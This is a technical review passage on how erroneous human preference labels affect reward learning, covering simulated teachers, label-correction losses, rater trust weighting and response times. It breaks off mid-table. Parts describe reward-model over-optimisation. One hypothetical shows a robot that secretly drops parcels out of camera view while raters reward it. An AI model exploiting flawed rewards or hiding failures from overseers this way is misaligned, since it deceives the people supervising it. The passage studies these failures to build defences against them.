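"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer. Half of all random answers are correct by luck, so this allowance corresponds to a flip rate of 5%. If the real flip rate is 10%, the allowance corrects only part of the error, and a true reward gap of 4 between two clips is estimated as 2.56, compared with 2.05 without the allowance. The allowance also limits the influence of any one mistake. When the network's predicted gap is 8, a wrong answer adds about 3 to the loss instead of 8. The 10% is an assumption about people, since the simulated oracle in the main experiments always preferred the clip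 with the higher true reward.

Comparisons remove the constant reward that a lenient supervisor adds to every step. The nearest equivalent in comparisons is a rater who favours the clip on the left. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that unequal flip rates are equivalent to equal ones here, because swapping the two clips only reverses the sign of the gap between their rewards. If the rater wrongly picks the left clip 20% of the time when the right one is better, but never makes the opposite mistake, and software places the clips at random, the flip rate is 10%. Random placement does not correct a bias towards a feature of the clips themselves, such as speed, or towards length in written answers.

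### Simulated teachers with known faults

For measuring what such errors do to a trained agent, *B-Pref* provides a perfect teacher and five imperfect ones, which differ from it in one way each. They all choose between clips of $H$ steps using an extended Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(1\succ2)=\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\big(r_t^1-r_t^2\big)\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of picking the better one approaches 1. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives earlier steps less weight.

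| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Random | Draws its answer from the formula with $\beta=1$, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Reverses the perfect answer 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Uses $\gamma=0.9$ and picks the clip with the higher weighted total |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough |
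| Indifferent | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |

The researchers trained PEBBLE and PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method, on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers, but often performed poorly with the random and mistaken teachers, the two that give wrong answers by chance.

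The random teacher causes trouble even though its errors are exactly the ones that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With unlimited answers, the network would recover the true gaps in reward. But the walking tasks allowed at most 2,000 comparisons, and the teacher's answers are least reliable early in training, when most clips earn little reward. It picks the worse of two clips 27% of the time if their totals are 2 and 1, but almost never if they are 40 and 20.

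On the four-legged robot, the harder of the two walking tasks, the skipping and indifferent teachers were more useful than the perfect one. A perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally bad, and its answer doesn't show how much better the winner was. Labeling such a pair equal gives the network some information about the size of the gap.

The short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of the clip. In the walking tasks, where clips have 50 steps, the last 10 steps carry about 65% of the weight. *B-Pref*'s discussion of the results draws no general conclusion about this teacher. More answers about the same pairs would not correct its bias, but more varied clips might. If the recordings are cut at random points, the same moment can fall at the end of one clip and the start of another. The reward model receives only states and actions, so it cannot learn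 that position matters, and the uneven weights should partly average out over many clips.

### Which pairs the rater gets wrong

A rater with a flip rate of 20% may be equally likely to err on any pair, or may judge easy pairs perfectly and guess on hard ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares several such patterns at equal overall error rates. "Uniform" errors are equally likely on any pair. "Similarity" errors are more likely when the two clips resemble each other step by step. "Margin" errors fall on the pairs whose total rewards are closest under the current reward model. A fourth pattern combines similarity and margin. All the agents used *RIME* (2024), which filters out suspicious answers. The table gives the average final return over five runs for a simulated running robot.

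| Where the errors fall | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similarity | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Margin | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Similarity and margin | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

When 40% of the answers were wrong, the robot still learned to run if the errors were uniform or fell on similar clips, but it learned nothing if they fell on pairs for which the reward model predicted similar totals. Similar clips usually have similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. But the model can also predict similar totals for two clips because it hasn't yet learned what separates them, and wrong answers about those pairs corrupt the information that would improve it most.

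The pattern differed between robots. For a two-legged walker, margin errors were about as harmful as uniform ones at a 40% error rate (returns of 113 and 120) and somewhat less harmful at lower rates. Returns also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations often above 100, so small differences in the table mean little.

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, as raters. The smallest model was wrong on 45.8% of comparisons between images of a pole balancing on a cart. An agent trained on its answers still reached a return of −201, where values nearer zero are better, compared with −2,237 for training with the same share of uniform flips. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, and it could distinguish an upright pole from a fallen one. But in a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, no agent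 trained on any of the models' answers learned to succeed. The models sometimes missed the ball when the goal partly hid it, a mistake that a person could also make.

How much a model has to learn from the labels also matters. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, first trained a model on recorded behaviour without any rewards. The model learned which states tend to follow which, and what policies are possible. The method then needed comparisons mainly to identify the task, which it represents as a list of 50 or 100 numbers, although it also fine-tunes the rest of the model. On the four-legged robot's tasks, its performance declined only gradually as the flip rate rose to 20%, and it still outperformed every competing method. Near 50%, every method got worse and most of the advantage disappeared.

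### Training too hard on a noisy reward model

The effects of continuing to optimise an imperfect reward model are clearest in language models. At first, both the reward model's score and the true quality of the answers rise. Later, the score keeps rising but the quality falls, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

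To measure overoptimisation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores count as the truth. The gold model compares pairs of answers, and its choices train a smaller proxy reward model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated this design and also reversed 25% of the gold model's choices. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their proxies had 44 million. They optimised the answers with best-of-$n$ sampling and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers, up to 12,500 in these tests, and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

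Over-optimisation occurred even without flipped labels, so rater error is not its only cause, but flipped labels made it harder to prevent. In best-of-$n$ sampling, averaging the scores of five proxies prevented it when the labels were correct. When 25% of labels were flipped, the gold score began to fall as $n$ grew, despite the averaging. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the proxies, still prevented over-optimisation. In PPO with a single proxy trained on flipped labels, preventing it required a penalty of 0.2 on divergence from the original model, which also gave up much of the possible improvement. A divergence penalty of 0.01 was enough when PPO used the lowest of five proxies' scores or the disagreement penalty.

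The flips also made the five proxies disagree more from the start. When the language model maximised their average score, the disagreement grew to about 2.5 times its initial level, which suggests the language model was moving towards answers that only some of the proxies overrated. All five trained on the same flipped labels and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. A bias shared by the raters would probably affect all five similarly, so their disagreement would not reveal it.

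Smaller error rates also do harm. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), flipping 15% of the labels lowered the gold score of every algorithm compared. In a separate test, human judges found that a model trained with plain PPO had improved after 79 steps but was much worse after 158, although its proxy score rose throughout.

A reward model's accuracy on standard tests reveals little about the errors it has learned from raters. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded comparisons, which record how much better one answer is, and tested them on two standard sets of answer pairs. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers shifted all the grades in one direction, and it declined gradually as they replaced more of the labels with random ones. It held up best on safety and fell more on reasoning and difficult conversations.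 But these tests use answers written in advance, whereas training pushes a language model towards answers with unusually high scores. A reward model can be right about most ordinary pairs and still badly wrong about those answers.

### Do simulated raters err as people do?

A simulated rater can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still give misleading results. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared three sources of training labels for a 7-billion-parameter language model: 16 crowdworkers, GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt, and a mixture of 13 simulated raters, built from several language models and prompts, with 25% of their answers flipped. The single-prompt GPT-4 rater matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%).

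Labels from the crowdworkers and from the mixture led to over-optimisation, but GPT-4's labels did not. GPT-4's labels also made best-of-1,024 sampling look much better than PPO, whereas people preferred the results of PPO. The likely reason is that GPT-4's labels were more consistent. A single human answer differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 43% for the mixture and 10% for GPT-4. In each case, the source of the training labels also judged the finished models, so any preference peculiar to GPT-4 would have counted as quality in both training and testing.

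The consistent rater was better than the mixture for training a model that people like. The model trained with PPO on GPT-4's labels beat a reference model in 50% of human judgements, compared with 43% for the one trained on the mixture's labels and 55% for the one trained on human labels. The win rate before reinforcement learning was 44%, so training on the mixture's labels brought no improvement. An agent learns more from a rater without realistic errors, but such errors are useful for choosing between training methods, since the rankings of methods under the mixture and under people were closely correlated.

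Treating raters' errors as random flips also ignores preferences that raters share. The crowdworkers and the simulated raters preferred longer answers, and using a learned reward to choose the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Randomly flipping a perfect oracle's labels would not produce this effect.

### How often two raters agree

If two raters err independently at the same rate $\varepsilon$, and each pair has one right answer, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

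$$P(\text{agree})=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$$

Agreement rates can therefore give a rough estimate of the flip rate, though they vary widely with the material. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), two raters choosing which of two captions better matched its image agreed 95% of the time on average. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing long research reports agreed on 71.4% of pairs, more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life. *AttuneBench* (2026) asked three people to compare language models' replies for emotional intelligence. They agreed 57.6% of the time, and one pair of raters agreed no more often than chance.

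| Material | Agreement between two raters | Implied flip rate | Largest gap that a pair can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 95% | 3% | 3.6 |
| Research reports | 71.4% | 17% | 1.6 |
| Emotional intelligence | 57.6% | 31% | 0.8 |

Error rates inferred from disagreement can be too low when raters share a bias and make the same mistakes, and too high when close pairs divide even careful raters, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. The formula also shows that the disagreement rate differs from the error rate. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of their labels because human raters often disagree about 25% of the time. If errors are independent, a flip rate of 15% is enough to produce that much disagreement, and flipping 25% would make two raters disagree on 37.5% of pairs. Their simulation therefore represents rather unreliable raters, though still within the 60% to 75%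 agreement they cite.

The number of possible answers also affects agreement. In *SocialArena* (2026), all three raters gave the same answer for only 39% of items, but they chose from four answers, and random guessing would have produced unanimous agreement on 6%.

People seem to be more consistent when they compare items than when they score them, as Christiano and colleagues found with robots. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that individuals' rankings were closer to the group's when people compared pairs than when they scored items singly. When scoring, one rater gave the highest or lowest possible score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

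Averaging can hide much of the disagreement between raters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons of answers from six language models. Two experts using a five-point scale gave different ratings for 50.1% of items, yet the experts as a group ranked the six models in the same order as crowdworkers did. Each model's position in such a ranking is based on thousands of judgements. Errors about single items matter more for a reward model, because it has to score individual answers and training then favours those with the highest scores.

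Some disagreement between raters reflects different preferences rather than errors. If two thirds of users want a robot to move gently and one third want it to move fast, a single reward model fitted to their pooled answers treats the minority as noise and gives gentle movement a reward $\ln 2\approx0.69$ higher than fast movement. The robot will then move gently for everyone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, instead sort users into a few groups with similar preferences and train a reward model and a policy for each group. They use "good" and "bad" labels on single clips, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons.

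### When people contradict the reference reward

In the experiments with simulated oracles, the task's own reward counts as the truth. Yang and colleagues checked that reward against two sets of human comparisons for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. People's choices contradicted the reward for 60% of the pairs in one set and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues call this disagreement noise and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method in these tasks.

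Carelessness alone cannot explain why raters would contradict the reward more than 50% of the time, because a rater who answers at random contradicts it half the time. The excess may be due to chance if the sets of comparisons are small. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a rate of 60% would be only two standard errors above half. With 1,000 comparisons, the same rate would be strong evidence that people consistently preferred something the reward ignores or even penalises.

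The scores of policies trained on these labels don't establish whether 60% of the labels were truly wrong. If they were, the fitted gaps would have the wrong sign, and an agent that followed them should do badly on the task's reward. Yet Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 on the first set and 89.0 on the second. An earlier method, DPPO, scored 76.3 and 75.1, while a third, LiRE, scored only 4.5 and 14.4. However, for the pen tasks, Yang and colleagues also trained their policy to copy the recorded behaviour, which can produce a good score regardless of the labels. Training again with shuffled labels would show how much the human answers contributed.

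Disagreements between raters and the reference reward can come from the reward as well as from the raters. The standard rewards for many simulated robots include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from their tasks because a person watching a clip cannot see torques. If they had kept it, a rater who judged every clip perfectly by eye would sometimes have contradicted the reward.

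Human labels that disagree with an oracle's can also train a better agent. Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer clips in which Ant, a four-legged robot, stood upright. Agents trained on these labels scored clearly higher on the task's own reward than agents trained on the oracle's. In the racing game Enduro, raters tended to favour any progress towards passing another car. Agents learned less from the oracle, which followed the game's score, because random driving rarely increases that score. In most of the other Atari games, human labels were about as useful as the oracle's or slightly less so, often matching the results of 40% fewer oracle labels. In Q*bert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels came from a single training run, so the differences between games are uncertain.

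For the robot hand, asking several people about the same pairs would help distinguish between the two explanations. If each person independently gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, two of them will agree on only 52% of pairs. If they agree on 90%, they are judging by a common standard that differs from the reward. The designer would then need to learn whether the raters are all missing something that the clips don't show, or whether the reward leaves out something that people care about.

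## Which corrections for wrong labels work, and against which errors?

A designer who suspects that some labels are wrong can give them less weight, discard them or reverse them. Each correction relies on information that the labels don't contain, such as the error rate or a few checked answers. If that information is wrong, the correction can do more harm than the errors.

### When the designer knows the flip rate

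Suppose raters compare two clips and report the wrong one with a known probability $\varepsilon$. Let $g$ be the reward model's predicted gap in favour of the clip that the rater reported as better. The ordinary loss is $\ell(g)=-\ln\sigma(g)$, and the opposite answer would give $\ell(-g)$. Label smoothing mixes the two:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-g)$$

The unbiased loss subtracts the second term instead, and rescales the result:

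$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Researchers have applied both corrections to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Mitchell described the smoothed version in 2023. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan used the unbiased loss in their 2024 method, provably robust DPO (rDPO).

The unbiased loss applies the idea of the surrogate reward to a loss. Take a pair in which the first clip is the right answer, and let $g$ now be the gap in that clip's favour. A flipped label reverses the sign of $g$, so the average loss is

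$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\ell(g)-\varepsilon\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-g)-\varepsilon\ell(g)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(g)$$

With enough labels, the reward model therefore learns the same rewards as it would from clean labels. Label smoothing does not achieve this. When 10% of labels are flipped, a true gap of 4 shrinks to 2.05 without correction and to 1.44 with smoothing.

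The unbiased loss has higher variance than the ordinary loss. Flipping a label changes the ordinary loss by $g$ but the unbiased loss by $g/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 times as much at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and five times as much at 0.4. Smoothing multiplies the change by $1-2\varepsilon$, which makes training steadier but increases bias.

The danger is greatest when a pair has only one label. Because $\ell(-g)=\ell(g)+g$, smoothing adds $\varepsilon g$ to the ordinary loss, while the unbiased loss subtracts $\varepsilon g/(1-2\varepsilon)$. A network flexible enough to fit each pair separately can lower the unbiased loss without limit by widening the gap $g$ in favour of the reported clip, even if the report is wrong. With smoothing, the loss is smallest at a gap of about 2.20 when $\varepsilon=0.1$.

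A third option is to put the flip rate inside the predicted probability, as Christiano and colleagues did to allow for random answers. The loss is then $-\ln[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(g)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)]$. Minimizing this loss also recovers the true gap with enough labels. The table shows how strongly one answer pushes the gap towards the reported clip when $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Correction | Model favours the reported clip by 4 | Model is undecided | Model favours the other clip by 4 |
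|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothing | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Unbiased loss | 0.14 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| Flip rate inside the probability | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Including the flip rate in the probability means that answers contradicting a confident prediction have almost no effect on the model. This helps when the prediction is right, but if early mistakes have made the model confident in a wrong prediction, the answers that could correct it will have almost no effect either.

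Guessing the flip rate too low only leaves part of the error uncorrected, but guessing too high can be worse. If the true rate is 10% and the designer assumes 20%, then for two clips with a true reward gap of 4, the model would have to prefer the better clip with a probability of 114% to fit the labels. No reward gap can produce a probability above 100%, so the learned gap keeps growing until training stops.

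### Filtering out suspicious answers

*RIME*, the 2024 filter used in the experiments with running and walking robots, checks each comparison separately for errors. It scores an answer by its divergence from the reward model's prediction, which is the ordinary loss when the answer is definite. An answer the model gave a 98% probability scores 0.02, and one it gave 2% scores about 4. *RIME* trains on answers with low scores and reverses those with very high ones. This works because neural networks usually learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions, and random flips have no pattern to learn.

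*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, also from 2024, gives each comparison $i$ its own outlier term $\delta_i$ and charges for using it:

$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\ \sum_i\big[\ell(g_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|\big]$$

If an answer fits the reward model reasonably well, the loss is lowest at $\delta_i=0$. If it fits badly, the outlier term absorbs the mismatch, so the answer's influence on the reward never exceeds $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.6$, an answer that contradicts a predicted gap of 4 has an influence of 0.6 instead of 0.98. As Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, the method's guarantee requires the number of outliers to grow more slowly than the number of comparisons. Raters with a steady 10% error rate do not meet that condition.

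Both methods assume that wrong answers are scattered and therefore look out of place. Most of their successors use more information. TREND (2025) has three reward models select answers that look correct for one another, and also needs demonstrations of the task. Other recent methods estimate how reliable each rater is, or which kinds of examples cause mistakes.

In a January 2026 study of feature-dependent noise, Li and colleagues tested *RIME* and three methods with no protection against wrong answers. At least one of those three beat *RIME* in 94% of cases for the running robot, 63% for the two-legged walker and 56% for the four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, each would be beaten by at least one other about 75% of the time, so *RIME* was still better than average on the walker and the four-legged robot. On the running robot, filtering seems to have been a handicap.

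A filter can fail on margin errors because the reward model predicts nearly equal totals for these pairs, so either answer scores about 0.69 and the wrong ones do not stand out. Li and colleagues also designed errors to evade *RIME* by corrupting the pairs where the reward model already rated the wrong answer higher. With 40% of answers wrong, the running robot's return was 26 with the designed errors, compared with 309 with uniform errors. But the walker did better with the designed errors than with uniform ones (217 against 120), although the results varied widely between runs.

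A method that trains on its own predictions can also amplify mistakes. SURF, which uses the learned reward model to label extra pairs, often performed worst of the four.

### Filtering live praise and criticism

Real-time feedback gives a filter fewer labels, because the trainer can label only so many actions. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) adds a filter to Deep COACH, a version of COACH with a neural network as its policy. It first trains a classifier on a few dozen correct labels to predict whether an action deserves "good" or "bad". It then sorts the labels in each batch of feedback by the classifier's loss. If the flip rate is 30%, it keeps the 70% of labels with the lowest losses, reverses some of those with the highest and drops the rest. The policy and the classifier both learn from the cleaned batch.

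In the CANDERE-COACH experiments, a scripted teacher labeled each action by comparing it with an expert's choice, and a fixed share of the labels was flipped. With unlimited feedback, plain Deep COACH still learned to balance a pole when 40% of labels were wrong, though slowly. With a limited budget, it performed worse. CANDERE-COACH beat Deep COACH at 30% flips on all three tasks: balancing a pole, fetching a key to open a door and landing a spacecraft. At 40%, CANDERE-COACH still had the best scores, but its pole-balancing was unstable and its lander fell short of the score that counts as a success.

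Reversing suspicious labels mattered most on the hardest task, where a version that only discarded them never learned to land. The classifier also had to keep learning. In pole-balancing with 30% of labels flipped and 25 clean labels, a classifier that stopped learning after its initial training left about 70% of the labels correct, no better than the unfiltered feedback. One that kept learning raised that to about 95%, because it adapted as the agent reached new situations.

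The algorithm needs the flip rate as an input, but designers working with people seldom know it. Li (2024), in *CANOR COACH*, a thesis on the same method under another name, tried to estimate it by counting conflicting labels in similar states. For a true rate of 40%, the estimate was 38% with 5,000 labels and 28% with 500. A filter set to 28% keeps 72% of each batch, but only 60% of the labels are correct, so at least a sixth of what it keeps must be wrong. The method also needs fairly clean initial labels. When 30% of those were wrong too, it no longer beat plain Deep COACH.

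Another problem with using this filter on people is that it assumes each action in each state has one correct label, whereas COACH was designed for trainers whose standards rise. A classifier trained on a supervisor's early praise for the corridor turn could treat later criticism of that turn as a mistake and change it to praise. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the scripted teacher's standards never changed.

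### Errors that depend on the example

If long answers confuse raters, the flip rate varies from pair to pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a rate $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair from features such as the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is and how far apart the language model already places the two answers. It then uses $\varepsilon_x$ in the loss with the flip rate inside the probability. When $\varepsilon_x$ exceeds one half, the correction reverses the label.

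To test this, the researchers used a formula based on such features to choose which labels to flip, then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on the resulting data. They measured how often the model identified the better answer in clean pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of rated answers.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
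| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 62.6% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Unbiased loss | 70.1% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| A flip rate for each pair | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

The unbiased loss beat smoothing until 40% of the labels were flipped, when it fell below chance. The drop fits the loss's higher variance, but the loss also assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, which was false here. The software flipped every pair with a formula score above 0.8, so some kinds of pair had almost entirely wrong labels while others were untouched.

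The same rule made the test easy for the new method. Once it had found the boundary between flipped and unflipped pairs, it could reverse the wrong labels almost perfectly, so accuracy hardly depended on how many there were. Human mistakes are unlikely to have such a sharp boundary. The quality of the generated text also differed less than the table suggests. With 40% flips, a judging model preferred the corrected model's answers to those of its starting point 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for plain DPO. The gap was larger on a second dataset, where the good and bad answers differ more, at 78.6% compared with 26.9%.

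The method also depends on the language model being mostly right before it starts to correct labels. On that second dataset, with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with a warm-up period for the flip-rate model and 77% to 85% without one. The proof that the estimated flip rates converge assumes the preference model is already exactly right.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose 70% of the ratings for one kind of answer are "good". Perhaps 70% of those answers are good and the raters made no mistakes, or perhaps all of them are good and the raters rejected 30% by mistake. More ratings would make the 70% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right.

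Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a few checked labels to separate them. Their method is for "good" or "bad" ratings of single answers, such as likes in an app. For each answer $x$, a small network estimates $\mu(x)$, the probability that a deserved "good" becomes a "bad", and $\nu(x)$, the probability of the opposite error. With $r=1$ for "good" and 0 for "bad", the recovered label is

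$$\hat r=\frac{r-\nu(x)}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}$$

The network adjusts its estimates until the recovered labels match the checked ones as closely as possible. It measures the match with optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. Two answers are farther apart if their labels differ or their texts are dissimilar, so each checked label mainly influences the estimates for similar answers. The reward model then trains with a version of the unbiased loss that uses both error rates for each example.

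Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest at rates that varied between answers. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in clean test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

| Reward model | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
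| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Much of the gain comes from using separate error rates. CleanRM's lead over TrainRef, which also uses clean labels, is smaller, and some competitors had better mean absolute error on every dataset. The main comparison also doesn't include a reward model trained on the clean 5% alone, which would show how much the noisy labels added. Still, the improvement carried over to the policy. When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with these reward models, its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.665 with no correction, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM.

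### Raters who differ in reliability

A rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because the designer can reverse the answers. With $\varepsilon=1$, the unbiased loss becomes $\ell(-g)$, the loss for the opposite answer. Suppose one rater errs 10% of the time and another 90%. If they give equal numbers of answers and the designer pools them, the overall flip rate is 50% and the labels carry no information about the correct answer. If the designer knows who gave which answer, they can reverse the second rater's answers, and both raters' labels are then wrong 10% of the time.

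Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn this from the answers. They give each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and fit it together with the reward:

$$P_k(1\succ2)=\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r_1-r_2)\big)$$

When $\alpha_k$ is positive, training uses the rater's answers as given. Near zero, the answers have little effect, and when $\alpha_k$ is negative, they are reversed. Suppose the reward model scores one clip 2 higher than another and a rater with $\alpha_k=0$ picks the lower-scoring clip. The update then lowers $\alpha_k$ by 1 times the step size. Picking the higher-scoring clip would raise it by the same amount. The $\alpha_k$ of a rater who guesses therefore stays near zero on average, while that of a rater who consistently disagrees with the reward model becomes negative.

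The formula is seriously ambiguous because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted answers unchanged. The data therefore fit equally well with a model in which the good raters are wrong and the agent should do the opposite of what they want. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting all rewards at zero and trusting all raters equally at first, so the first update is in effect a majority vote.

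In simulations with three reliable raters and one who opposed them, this method found the correct sign in all 200 runs. Starting from large random rewards found it in only 36% of runs. With one reliable rater and three opponents, the majority vote chose the wrong sign every time. In a larger test with ten raters, the method was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered opponents, and close to chance when the two groups were the same size.

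Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots using four raters, one of whom gave reversed preferences. No two raters judged the same pair, so the method could not compare their answers directly. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the method reached a success rate of about 85%. *RIME* reached roughly half that, and PEBBLE stayed near zero. *RIME* was not designed for this kind of error, as it evaluates each answer without using the rater's identity.

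With five raters and only 500 comparisons, an opponent was more useful than a guesser. A walking robot scored 533 with two reliable raters, two guessers and an opponent, but only 263 when a third guesser replaced the opponent. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Raters who switched at random between honest and reversed answers were harder to use, and the method mostly ignored them.

Inverting a rater's answers assumes that everybody wants the same thing. If most users want a robot to move gently, the minority who like speed could get negative trust values. Their answers would then count as votes for moving more gently, which is worse for them than having no vote. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override legitimate minority views in this way.

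How much additional raters help depends on whether their errors are random or systematic. Shi and colleagues consider an agent that makes $K$ attempts and gets one answer from each of $M$ raters after every attempt. Each answer compares the attempt with a fixed reference policy. For each rater, they add up the differences between the rater's probability of preferring the attempt and the ideal probability, and assume that the total is at most $\omega$. Regret is the total shortfall in how often the agent's behaviour should beat the reference, compared with the best policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, their algorithm guarantees a regret of at most

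$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$$

With 10,000 attempts, going from one rater to 25 cuts the first term from 100 to 20. If $\omega=50$, the second term stays at 50 however many raters the designer hires. Shi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Averaging the answers can do much worse, with regret that grows as $\omega\sqrt K$, or 5,000 in this example. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons it is still uncertain about, where a biased answer would have the most influence. Ni and Lai use similar weights against an adversary and fix each weight before the answer arrives. In their simulations, the weights reduced regret under all four attacks tested.

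Even random flips can count as bias here. If the ideal probability is 98% and a rater flips 10% of answers, the reported probability is about 88.4%. Each such comparison adds nearly 0.1 to $\omega$, which would reach about 960 after 10,000 comparisons. For raters with a steady flip rate, the guarantee therefore becomes useful only after a correction for the flips.

### An error that every rater shares

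Suppose five supervisors judge clips of the delivery robot filmed by the same camera. In some clips the robot appears to hand over the parcel but drops it behind the office door. Because the camera doesn't show the drop, all five can prefer those clips every time.

Their answers to the same clips would be identical if dropping the parcel were the better behaviour, so any method that uses only those answers must learn the same reward in both cases.

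Several of the corrections would make matters worse. Suppose a sixth supervisor stands inside the office and objects whenever the parcel falls. RIME would classify these objections as implausible and might reverse them. If most of the sixth supervisor's answers concerned such clips, the method of Hosseini and colleagues could give that supervisor negative trust, so that each objection counted in favour of dropping parcels. CleanRM could correct the error only if whoever checked the labels had also seen behind the door.

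## What does the time a person takes to answer reveal?

The time a person takes to answer can show how strong their preference is, which the label doesn't record. A supervisor comparing two clips of a delivery robot will answer almost at once if the robot hits somebody in one of them, but will hesitate if the clips are about equally good, and the label can be the same in both cases. By contrast, the reaction delay in live praise and criticism only obscures which action the person meant.

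Software can easily record how long a person takes to answer, with no extra effort from the person. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop where customers skip nearly every product. Every skip gets the same label, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

### Evidence that builds up to a choice

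The usual explanation in psychology is the drift-diffusion model, which goes back to work by Ratcliff in 1978. It treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. After deciding for a time $\tau$, the person has accumulated

$$E(\tau)=\mu\tau+B(\tau)$$

where $\mu$ is the difference in reward between the two options and $B(\tau)$ is random noise with variance $\tau$. The person picks the first option when the evidence reaches an upper boundary $a$, and the second when it reaches $-a$. Let $y$ be 1 for the first option and −1 for the second, and let $t$ be the time taken. With boundaries at 1 and −1, the averages are

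$$\mathbb{E}[y]=\tanh\mu,\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{\tanh\mu}{\mu},\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[y]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}=\mu$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. One unit of time is the average time a person with no preference takes to answer.

| Reward difference μ | Better option chosen | Mean choice | Mean time | Answers needed without times, as a multiple |
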